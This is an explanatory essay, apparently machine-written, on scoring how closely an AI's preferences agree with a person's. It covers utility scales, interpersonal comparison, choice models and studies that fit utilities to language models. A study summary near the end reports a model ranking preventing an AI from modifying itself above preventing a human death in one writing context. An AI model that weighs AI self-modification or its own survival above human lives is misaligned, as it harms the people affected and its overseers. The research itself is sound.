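# Measuring how far an AI's preferences agree with people's without comparing utilities between them

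## What a utility number means and what counts as comparing two parties

An agreement score is a number meant to measure how closely an AI's preferences match those of one or more people. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have a use for such a score, and most already describe preferences with numbers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the main methods for learning from human choices and judgments assume that a utility or reward function models people's preferences well. Researchers then typically describe misalignment as a mismatch between the function a system has learned and the one people intended.

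A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that a party, whether a person or an AI, prefers whichever option, or gamble over options, has the higher expected number. Many different sets of numbers represent the same preferences equally well, so each party's numbers are in units of its own. Subtracting a person's numbers from an AI's therefore doesn't measure how far apart their preferences are. Anyone comparing the two first has to find out which features of the numbers come from the preferences and which come from an arbitrary choice of scale.

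### From lotteries to utilities

If a party can compare any two options on a finite list and its preferences never form a cycle, numbers can represent its ranking, with higher numbers for the options it prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 1000, 2, 1.

To measure how far apart the options lie, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used *lotteries*, gambles that yield each option with a stated probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until they no longer care which they take. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the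 way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Each number in the second set is four times the matching number in the first, plus one, and both sets fit the same choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for any party whose preferences over lotteries are complete and free of circles and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

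How much freedom is left in the numbers? *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), an alignment paper, has a short proof for the case where the lotteries are AI policies, meaning the probabilities with which a system gives each possible response. Say that *u* and *w* both represent the same preferences. They order everything the same way, so *w* = *f*(*u*) for some increasing function *f*. On both scales, the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. If the parts have utilities *s* and *t* on the first scale, and the mixture gives them weights *λ* and 1 − *λ*, it follows that

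*f*(*λs* + (1 − *λ*)*t*) = *λf*(*s*) + (1 − *λ*)*f*(*t*).

An increasing function with this property for all mixtures must be a straight line, so *w* = *αu* + *β* with *α* greater than zero. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a *positive affine rescaling*. A change to a utility function preserves preferences over lotteries if and only if it is a positive affine rescaling. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zero points and degree sizes, and neither is more correct.

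Take a human and an AI with preferences over four options, say four possible ways of handling a request.

| Option | Human's utility | AI's utility | AI's utility times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| b | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| c | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human ranks them a, b, c, d. The AI ranks them b, c, a, d, and the last column gives the same ranking. On the original numbers, the AI is indifferent between c and a lottery with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. It is still indifferent on the new numbers, since 0.6 × 100 = 60. Every expected utility is ten times as large, so the AI's preference between any two lotteries stays the same. An observer who recorded every choice the AI ever made could not tell which column was the "real" one, and it would be wrong to read the last column as describing an AI that wants things ten times as badly.

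Differences within one column do have a behavioural meaning. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a party's gain from b to a is larger than its gain from d to c exactly when it prefers an even chance of a or d to an even chance of b or c. The human's gains are 4 and 2, so the human should prefer the first lottery (expected utility 5) to the second (expected utility 4), and one could check this by offering the choice.

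All of this depends on conditions that real preferences may not meet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often cannot rank options that involve incommensurable values, and that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. A party with gaps in its ranking has no single utility function to compare with anyone's. An older objection, which Harsanyi attributes to Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls and rejects, is that utility numbers built from lotteries express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. This objection matters a good deal if the numbers are read as amounts of welfare, but hardly at all if they are used to predict what a party will choose under risk.

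### Three kinds of scale and one test

The human's numbers can be read as three kinds of scale. An *ordering* allows any change that keeps the order, such as raising b from 6 to 9. But that change raises the expected utility of an even chance of b or c from 4 to 5.5, above that of an even chance of a or d, so an ordering cannot support claims about lotteries. Preferences over lotteries give a scale with a *free zero and unit*, which fixes the ratios between gaps. A scale with a *fixed zero* and a free unit, like mass, also fixes the ratios between the numbers themselves. A stone that weighs twice as much as another in grams also does so in pounds. Temperature ratios in Celsius don't carry over to Fahrenheit, where 20°C and 10°C become 68°F and 50°F.

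A fixed zero for utility would need a real dividing line, such as one between pleasure and pain, and choices among lotteries do not provide one. In the table, both parties have a utility of 0 at d only because d is the worst option for each and the scales happen to start at the worst option.

Under the *invariance test*, set out by the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1959) in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, a statement that uses numerical measurements is empirically meaningful only if its truth does not change when the scale is replaced by an equally good one. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" fails this test because its truth depends on the unit, whereas "the mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in any unit.

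Each party's utility scale can be replaced without changing the other's. The relevant change is therefore *independent rescaling*, which applies a separate positive affine rescaling to each party's utilities. The statement "The human prefers a to b and the AI prefers b to a" remains true under any independent rescaling. "The AI values b more than the human does" is true if the AI's utility for b is 10 and the human's is 6, but it becomes false when the AI's utilities are divided by ten.

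Some statements that mention both parties do pass, because rescaling doesn't change them. The gap between b and c is 4 for both the human and the AI, which is 40% of the distance between each party's best and worst options. Rescaling can make the two gaps differ, but it leaves both percentages at 40%. Concluding that getting c instead of b would be an equal loss to both requires a further assumption, that the whole distance from worst to best matters equally to each party, and no choice by either party can confirm it.

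The test detects dependence on arbitrary units, but a statement or score can easily pass it without being informative. "Either the AI gains more than the human or it does not" is true on every scale, and a score that returned the same number for every pair of parties would stay the same under any rescaling.

### What an interpersonal comparison claims

An *interpersonal comparison* is a claim that one party's utility level or utility gain is larger than, or equal to, another's. The name comes from economics, where the parties are people and "utility" in this debate means something like welfare or satisfaction. The same formal question arises when one party is an AI, whether or not the AI feels anything.

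Comparing levels of utility is different from comparing gains. "The human with option b is better off than the AI with option c" compares levels. "Moving from c to b helps the human more than it helps the AI" compares gains, and could be true whichever of them is better off. Harsanyi points out that utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, requires comparing only gains, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule of helping whoever is worst off, associated with Rawls, requires comparing levels.

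List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, adds a third kind of claim, that a party's utility is above, at or below a significant zero, and works out which claims survive under which assumptions. The main cases, put in terms of two parties, are these:

| What the scales share | Permitted changes | Levels | Gains | Above or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each gives an order only | Any order-preserving change, separately for each | No | No | No |
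| Nothing; each comes from lotteries | Independent rescaling | No | No | No |
| A significant zero | Separate positive multipliers | No | No | Yes |
| A unit | One multiplier for both, separate constants | No | Yes | No |
| A unit and an arbitrary zero | One multiplier and one constant for both | Yes | Yes | No |
| A unit and a significant zero | One multiplier for both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A careful experimenter who offers lotteries to a human and to an AI can reach the second row of the table. Offering more lotteries would make each party's utility numbers more precise, but it would not get the experimenter to a lower row.

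Two equalities between the human's scale and the AI's are enough to convert one into the other. Suppose we learned that the human is as well off with a as the AI is with b, and that the two are equally well off with d. The human's gain from d to a then equals the AI's gain from d to b. Lotteries relate every other gain to these, so all gains become comparable. Harsanyi uses this argument to show that anyone who accepts lottery-based utilities and compares levels must also compare gains.

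### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's reply

William Stanley Jevons doubted in 1871 that anyone could learn such a thing. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that we should never discover the difference if it ran in the same ratio in all directions. *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983) quotes the passage at length. The tenfold column of the example shows the same situation with a smaller multiplier.

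The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) gave the doubt its best-known form. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking will not help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and nothing else could settle it. Robbins imagined someone who insisted that members of a favoured caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We might find this hateful, but we could not refute it or prove our own assumption of equality. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are normative and have no place in pure science. But in 1938, in a passage that heads Peter Hammond's chapter *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1991), Robbins agreed that economists should make assumptions of this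 sort and explore what follows, denying only that the justification was scientific.

Harsanyi replies that we make these comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. We do it by imagining ourselves in the other person's circumstances and with their tastes. Harsanyi writes the utility of person *i* in position *A* as *V*(*A*, *R*), where *R* lists the features of upbringing, biology and experience that explain *i*'s tastes, and *V* stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Our estimates of *V* are poor, and worst for people whose background is far from our own, but these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless.

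Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects to comparing utilities by imagining oneself as someone else, because one cannot fully become a very different subject. Gandjour argues that Harsanyi's model still fails to compare the strengths of people's preferences. Narens and Luce question the everyday evidence. Couples who know each other well come to agree about whose preference is stronger, but their agreement doesn't show that they have found a common scale. Suppose the human in the example counts each AI unit as two human units, and the AI counts each human unit as half an AI unit. They will agree on every comparison. They would also agree on every comparison if the human used a fiftieth and the AI used fifty, but many of the verdicts would be reversed. Agreement shows that the two conversions are inverses of each other, but not whether either is right.

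Harsanyi's argument is weakest when the two parties are a human and an AI. It requires a single function *V* that covers both. People may have one because they share a psychology, but nothing in the argument shows that a trained network shares it too.

List accepts that evidence alone does not settle comparisons of utility between people, but denies that this makes them impossible. We can make them if we assign moral significance to certain states, or assume a fixed link between utility and something observable. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, make the idea of a link exact. They call utilities comparable when all of them are measured in a common outside unit, such that adding *t* units of some good raises everyone's utility number by exactly *t*. They do not claim that the resulting numbers reflect what anyone feels. Where several goods could serve as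 the unit, different choices will generally lead to different rankings of social outcomes, and choosing one takes further economic or normative considerations. The theory therefore still needs an outside assumption of the kind Robbins described, though it greatly narrows the choice.

### Wanting the same things and counting for as much

Robbins accepted comparing one person's order of preference with another's, but ruled out comparing the magnitudes supposed to lie behind those orders. Comparing orders shows whether two parties want the same things, while comparing magnitudes bears on how much each party's wants should count when they conflict. Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, discusses comparing magnitudes in bargaining, where people must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". The same problem motivates *Statistical normalization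 methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), which defends one way of rescaling utilities on the ground that it most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". Equal say is a standard of fairness, so people can dispute it even if they agree about what everyone prefers.

In the example, the human and the AI agree that b is better than c and that d is worst, and they disagree about a. Those facts hold on every scale. If someone must pick either a or b for both of them and does it by adding their utilities in the table, b wins by 16 to 14. Dividing the AI's utilities by ten changes none of its preferences, but a then wins by 10.4 to 7. Anyone who adds the utilities is therefore answering the second question, using a weight that nobody chose. Declining to choose any weight also creates a problem, since Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns group decisions made without comparing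 utilities between parties.

An agreement score is supposed to answer the first question. Even a designer who believes that an AI's preferences should count for nothing against a person's will want to know how far the two match.

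## Recovering the human's and the AI's utilities from their choices

Comparing a human's preferences with an AI's requires measuring both first. Choices between lotteries can reveal them, but this takes many careful questions. Researchers more often offer a person or model the same options many times, count how often each option is chosen, and fit utilities to the counts. This works because people and language models do not always answer the same question the same way, and they tend to waver more between options they value about equally.

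### From choice frequencies to numbers

The *Luce model*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, gives every option a positive number called its strength. A party picks each option with a probability proportional to its strength. If *u*(*x*) is the strength of *x*, then

P(*x* from menu *S*) = *u*(*x*) / (sum of the strengths of all options in *S*).

The *Bradley-Terry model* is the case with two options:

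P(*x* over *y*) = *u*(*x*) / (*u*(*x*) + *u*(*y*)).

If a person picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z two thirds of the time, the strengths of x and y are in the ratio 3 to 2, and those of y and z are in the ratio 2 to 1. Strengths of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for x, y and z fit both ratios and predict that the person will pick x over z 75% of the time. Real counts rarely fit this neatly, so analysts usually choose the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so the analyst can set the strength of x to 1.

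This person picks x 1.5 times as often as y, and the model also predicts that the ratio will stay at 1.5 when z is added to the menu or removed. This strong prediction is called *Luce's independence property*. It concerns a single chooser, unlike the similarly named condition that Arrow imposed on group decisions.

An analyst who wants utilities should use the logarithms of the strengths. Strengths carry information in their ratios, whereas utilities carry it in their differences, and logarithms turn ratios into differences. The probability of picking x over y depends only on the difference between ln *u*(*x*) and ln *u*(*y*). Multiplying every strength by a constant adds a constant to every logarithm, so these differences stay the same.

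### Choice noise sets the unit

A common explanation in machine learning for why a party wavers is that it has utilities but chooses noisily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this model under the name Boltzmann rationality. The party picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how consistent the party is. At *β* = 0 the choices are random, and as *β* grows, the party comes closer to always taking the best option.

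Choices reveal only the product *βU*. In the earlier example with options a to d, the human's utility was 10 for a and 6 for b. If *β* is 0.25, the products differ by 1, and the human picks a over b about 73% of the time. Multiplying the utilities by ten and dividing *β* by ten leaves every choice probability the same, so the analyst cannot tell the two cases apart and usually sets *β* to 1. Utility is then measured in units of *choice noise*, the randomness in a party's choices. One unit is the utility gap at which that party picks the better option about 73% of the time.

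Another common model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, draws a utility for each option from a bell curve at every choice and picks the option with the higher draw. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits this model to 12,500 comparisons that a language model made among 500 concepts, and fixes the standard deviation of every curve at 1. If two options' average utilities then differ by one unit, the language model is expected to pick the one with the higher average 76% of the time.

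Suppose an analyst fits a human's and an AI's utilities separately and puts both sets on one scale. If the AI has the same utilities as the human but twice the *β*, its fitted gaps will be twice as large. Anyone who compares the two sets directly will conclude that the AI cares twice as much about everything, when it is only more consistent. Comparing them directly is an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that both parties are equally noisy, so that a gap producing the same rate of inconsistent choices is equally large for both.

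The assumption is especially weak for language models, because the noise depends partly on a setting called the temperature. A model computes a score for each possible next word, divides the scores by the temperature, and draws a word at random, favouring those with higher scores. If the model answers a question with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the logarithm of the odds between "A" and "B". This also doubles every fitted utility gap, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

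Choices can also contain too little noise to reveal the size of the utility gaps. If a party always picks x over y, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The analyst then learns only the order and has to go back to lotteries to measure the gaps. Even learning the order requires assuming that the party pursues its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that choices alone cannot distinguish such a party from one that works against the opposite preferences. In the formula, reversing the signs of both *β* and *U* leaves *βU* unchanged.

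### The Luce Alignment Model

Things get harder when an AI chooses on a human's behalf, since its choices may reflect the human's preferences, its own, or some of each. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to separate them. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the human follows a Luce rule with strengths *u*, and the AI has a Luce rule of its own with strengths *v*. Each time it chooses, the AI follows the human's rule with probability *α* and its own with probability 1 − *α*:

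P_AI(*x* from *S*) = *α* P_H(*x* from *S*) + (1 − *α*) P_own(*x* from *S*).

Suleymanov calls *α* the AI's compliance and uses "alignment" for the similarity between *u* and *v*. An AI with very different preferences could still choose much as the human would if *α* is high.

In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the analyst sees the human's and the AI's choices, but not the AI's own rule. The paper's example has three options. The last column shows what the analyst recovers at the end.

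| Choice | Human | AI, as observed | AI's own rule, as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from {x, y, z} | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| y from {x, y, z} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| z from {x, y, z} | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x from {x, y} | 3/5 | 7/15 | 1/3 |
| x from {x, z} | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| y from {y, z} | 2/3 | 8/15 | 2/5 |

The human's choices satisfy Luce's independence property and give *u* = (1, 2/3, 1/3). The AI's choices violate the property because the AI picks x and y equally often when all three options are on the menu, but picks x only 7 times for every 8 times it picks y when z is removed.

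A mixture of two rules produces this pattern because removing z affects them differently. The AI picks z half the time under its own rule but only a sixth of the time under the human's. So when z is available, 5/8 of the AI's choices of x or y come from the human's rule, which favours x. When z is removed, that share drops to *α*, and the AI's own preference for y has more effect.

To get *α* from this, take two menus *S* and *T* that both contain x and y. Suleymanov defines the AI's own instability as

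*D* = P_AI(*x*, *S*) P_AI(*y*, *T*) − P_AI(*y*, *S*) P_AI(*x*, *T*),

which is zero whenever the ratio of x to y is the same in both menus. The composite instability *C* has the same form but crosses the two parties, using the AI's probabilities in one menu and the human's in the other:

*C* = P_AI(*x*, *S*) P_H(*y*, *T*) − P_AI(*y*, *S*) P_H(*x*, *T*) + P_H(*x*, *S*) P_AI(*y*, *T*) − P_H(*y*, *S*) P_AI(*x*, *T*).

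Let *M* be the composite instability of the human's rule and the AI's own rule. Each Luce rule has no instability by itself, so only the cross terms remain when we substitute the mixture into *D* and *C*. This gives *D* = *α*(1 − *α*)*M* and *C* = (1 − *α*)*M*, so *D*/*C* = *α*.

With *S* = {x, y, z} and *T* = {x, y}, *D* is 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45 and *C* is 2/45, so *α* = 1/2. To recover the AI's own choice probabilities, the analyst subtracts half the human's choice probability from the AI's observed one and divides by 1/2. For x on the full menu, this gives (1/3 − 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 1/6. Doing the same for every choice gives the last column of the table, and from it *v* = (1, 2, 3). The AI's own ranking is the reverse of the human's, which can't be seen from its choices on the full menu alone because it picks all three options equally often.

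The options y and z also give *α* = 1/2. Under the model, every usable pair of options must give the same value, so if different pairs give different values, the model is wrong. The pair x and z can't be used here because the AI picks them equally often in both menus, which makes the formula 0/0.

The proofs treat the choice probabilities as known exactly, but in practice estimating them precisely enough takes many observed choices. Removing z from the menu lowers x's share of the AI's choices of x or y only from 50% to about 47%. An analyst would need roughly 2,250 choices from each of the two menus for a change of that size to reach two standard errors. The method also needs menus of three or more options, while most studies of language models' preferences offer two at a time.

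### Full compliance, full alignment and swapped labels

The AI's choices can match the human's exactly either because *α* = 1 and the AI always follows the human's rule, or because *v* is proportional to *u* and it makes no difference which rule the AI follows. The data are identical in both cases, with *D* and *C* equal to zero, so the formula cannot distinguish them.

Suleymanov stresses that the two cases carry different risks. If a perfectly aligned AI's preferences drift a little, the human loses little. But if a perfectly compliant AI has preferences far from the human's, even a small fall in compliance could leave the human much worse off. Both AIs would get a perfect score on a measure that only compares their choices with the human's.

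In the field setting, the analyst sees only the AI's choices. Suleymanov shows that with four or more options, the analyst can recover both sets of strengths in all but a negligible set of cases. For each option, a cubic equation yields up to three candidate values, and the analyst keeps those that imply the same *α* for every option. In one example, the procedure recovers strengths of (1, 2, 4, 5) for the human and (1, 4/5, 2/5, 1/5) for the AI, with *α* = 3/4. However, it cannot determine which list is the human's, because an AI that follows the human three quarters of the time makes exactly the same choices as one with the two lists swapped that follows the human one quarter of the time.

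Suleymanov points out that the analyst still learns how far apart the two sets of preferences are. The analyst can measure this distance with any score that treats the two parties symmetrically, but must know which list is the human's to measure what the human loses.

### An AI with the same ranking and less noise

Under the model, an AI is aligned only if *v* = *λu* for some positive *λ*. On a log scale, the AI's utilities may differ from the human's by a constant, but they must have the same unit, which, as before, is set by the noise in their choices.

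Consider an AI with *v* = *u*². Squaring positive numbers keeps their order, so this AI ranks the options just as the human does. Its log strengths are exactly twice the human's. If they are utilities, the two parties therefore agree on every lottery too. But the AI wavers less:

| Choice | Human, *u* = (1, 2/3, 1/3) | AI, *v* = (1, 4/9, 1/9) |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 60% | 69% |
| x over z | 75% | 90% |
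| y over z | 67% | 80% |

Since *v* is not proportional to *u*, this AI counts as misaligned in the model. The laboratory method would give the same result. If the AI follows each rule half the time, it picks x 1.83 times as often as y from the pair and 1.85 times as often from the full menu. This difference violates the independence property, so the analyst would report that the AI has its own distinct preferences.

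Whether this verdict is a mistake depends on why the human's choices vary. Suleymanov's definition suits a person who varies their lunch because they like variety, since an AI that orders their favourite nine times in ten serves them badly. But a person who picks the worse of two insurance policies a quarter of the time, through haste, would welcome an AI that did so less often. For that person, a better definition would count an AI as aligned whenever *v* = *λu*^*k* for some positive *k*, which allows the human and the AI to differ in how noisy their choices are. This definition passes the test of independent rescaling.

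Some comparisons don't depend on how noisy the choices are. In the paper's example, the human's worst option is z and best is x, and y sits 63% of the way up from z to x on the scale of log strengths. The AI's worst option is x and its best is z, and y again sits 63% of the way up. If the AI's preferences were exactly opposite to the human's, y would sit at 37%. So although the two disagree about which option is best, both place y closer to their best option than to their worst. Doubling either party's consistency would not change this.

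### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this kind of fitting to language models on a large scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They presented the model with two of these as observations about the state of the world, asked which state it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they showed each pair in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm that repeatedly picked pairs whose outcomes had close fitted utilities and had appeared least often so far. They fitted a Thurstonian model, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.

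They did this for 18 open and 5 proprietary models. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. Larger models' choices also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. When answering free-text questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

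The lottery test by Mazeika and colleagues matters most for using the numbers as utilities, because the frequencies of choices between sure things may imply different gaps in utility than choices between gambles do. They fitted utilities to lotteries as well, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The error was smaller in larger models, though it did not vanish. This is some evidence that the two ways of measuring gaps roughly agree for large models.

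The results for cycles are less impressive than they sound, since a model can rank a kayak above an asteroid strike without making fine distinctions. The checks on noise are also limited. The fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, but correlation doesn't depend on the size of the unit, so it can't show whether the gaps stayed the same size.

When Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of two options, some models kept choosing the same letter. On close pairs, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it, and average the two orders to get 50%. The averaged data fit a utility model better, which supports their interpretation. But averaging can also change the unit in which the utilities are measured. If a model answers by letter on some share of all questions,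 averaging pulls every probability towards 50% and shrinks the fitted gaps between utilities, so a model with a stronger habit of picking "A" will seem to have weaker preferences about everything.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly, using the fitted preferences as a target for alignment.

### Stable preferences or products of the question

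Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, punctuation, wording or option labels. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models to choose between the same kinds of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They used 50 outcomes, few enough to ask about every pair, and collected 122,500 answers per model.

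The broad ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and most of the movement was in questions about human lives, animals and the AI's own survival, where a safety researcher would least want it. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

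Trhlik and colleagues also looked at exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a life. They set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. A difference in noise between contexts cannot explain this, because it changes only the unit of utility, which cancels in the ratio. Sampling error may explain some of it, since the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true rates were equal. Still, the utilities elicited from a model with a bare question differ a little from those it will have when deployed as a writing assistant.

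Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has one set of utilities even within a context. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four lists of 50 items, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If the answers came from a single noisy ranking, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than independent noise could explain, even when the prompt and order were fixed. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

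Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which a model first draws one of several rankings at random and then chooses by a Bradley-Terry rule. The mixture often predicted held-out answers better, especially for the dilemmas and the half-lives. Some of the rankings seem to reflect confusion more than values. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver third in population among the 50 cities, while its main ranking placed it 41st. Mixtures also can't fully explain the violations of the rule, because Gemma 4 31B's choices broke it too, even though the fit for that model put all its weight on a single ranking for three of the four lists.

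This is a difficulty for the Luce Alignment Model, which treats any violation of independence as a sign of two rules, one of them the human's. If an AI's own choices already mix several rankings, they will violate independence even without any human influence. Detecting the error would then depend on the check that every pair of options gives the same *α*.

Other evidence suggests that models' preferences are more stable. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. They found steady preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. But this kind of data can't distinguish a stronger preference from a less noisy one.

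Predicting a model's stated choices well doesn't guarantee much about its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The models then wrote entries for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Preferred outcomes failed to work as incentives, which the paper calls a "utility-behavior gap". Money does not provide a more consistent scale either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function in dollars can fit a model's answers to different kinds of question, and finds that the answers are inconsistent with each other.

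Together, these studies support using fitted utilities for coarse rankings of very different outcomes. They give much less support for using them to measure exact gaps between outcomes or to rank similar ones.

### People who change their minds

Recovering utilities from people's choices has its own difficulties. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, child dependents and past violent crimes. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

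People changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues take this link between difficulty and changed answers as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. But random noise would produce the same link under the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose least consistently between options of similar utility.

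Better evidence comes from the models they fitted to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least stable group of 153 people, a model trained on one session also predicted later answers less accurately as time went on in three of four tests. Under a neural Bradley-Terry model, that group's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than the most stable group's.

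Some people seem to have simplified their approach over time by relying on fewer features. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought. An AI should arguably follow their early answers if they were tired, and their later ones if they had worked out their views. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which happened from choices alone.

Pooling a person's sessions does not solve the problem. If the person's preferences really changed between sessions, the pooled data mix choices made under two rules, which violates the Luce Alignment Model's assumption that the human follows a single Luce rule. Fitting one rule to these data makes the change look like extra noise and shrinks the estimated gaps between utilities.

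### Options that a person cannot rank

Sometimes a person has no preference to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, yet not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

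A forced choice hides such gaps. Someone with a gap might answer at random, as might someone who is indifferent, and the fit gives the two options equal utility in both cases. Adding a small bonus, such as £100, to one option can help to tell them apart. An indifferent person should then choose that option, whereas a person with a gap may remain just as torn. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the language models that kept picking "A" as indifferent, but those models might have a gap instead.

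Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that allow for incomplete preferences, such as a separate utility for each value or an interval of utilities for each option. With intervals, a person prefers one option to another only if its whole interval lies above the other's.

### What a score can still report

An agreement score can be calculated without complete and unchanging preferences if it is given as a range. In the earlier example, the human ranked the options a, b, c, d and the AI ranked them b, c, a, d, so they agreed on four of the six pairs. If the human cannot rank a against b, they agree on four of the other five pairs. Over all six pairs, agreement is then between 4/6 and 5/6, depending on how the human would rank a and b, if they ever did. Forcing the human to choose would give a single figure, but that figure would partly depend on an arbitrary choice.

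When preferences shift over time or between tasks, researchers can report the date and task for each score, along with the lowest and highest scores across dates and tasks. It also helps to report how consistent the person's own answers are. If people depart from their usual answer in 6–20% of cases, an AI that always gave a person's usual answer would match only 80–94% of the answers they gave. An AI that scores 85% against a single session may therefore have little room to improve.

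## Testing which agreement formulas survive rescaling

After fitting utilities for a human and an AI, an analyst still has to turn the two lists into one number, and many formulas can do this. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's rule that analysts should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. This rule applies the invariance test to formulas, and several popular ones fail it when the human's and the AI's utilities are rescaled independently.

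### The general result

A score for two parties survives independent rescaling exactly when it depends only on the two parties' preferences over lotteries.

To prove this, let *S*(*u*, *v*) be the score a formula gives when the human's utilities are *u* and the AI's are *v*. Rescaling *u* and *v* independently changes neither party's preferences, so it can't change *S* if *S* depends only on those preferences.

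Conversely, suppose that no independent rescaling changes *S*. Take two pairs of utility functions, (*u*, *v*) and (*u*′, *v*′), that represent the same two sets of preferences. A party's utilities are unique up to positive affine rescaling, so *u*′ = *αu* + *β* and *v*′ = *γv* + *δ*, with *α* and *γ* greater than zero. The second pair is therefore an independent rescaling of the first, so *S*(*u*′, *v*′) = *S*(*u*, *v*). This means *S* depends only on the two sets of preferences.

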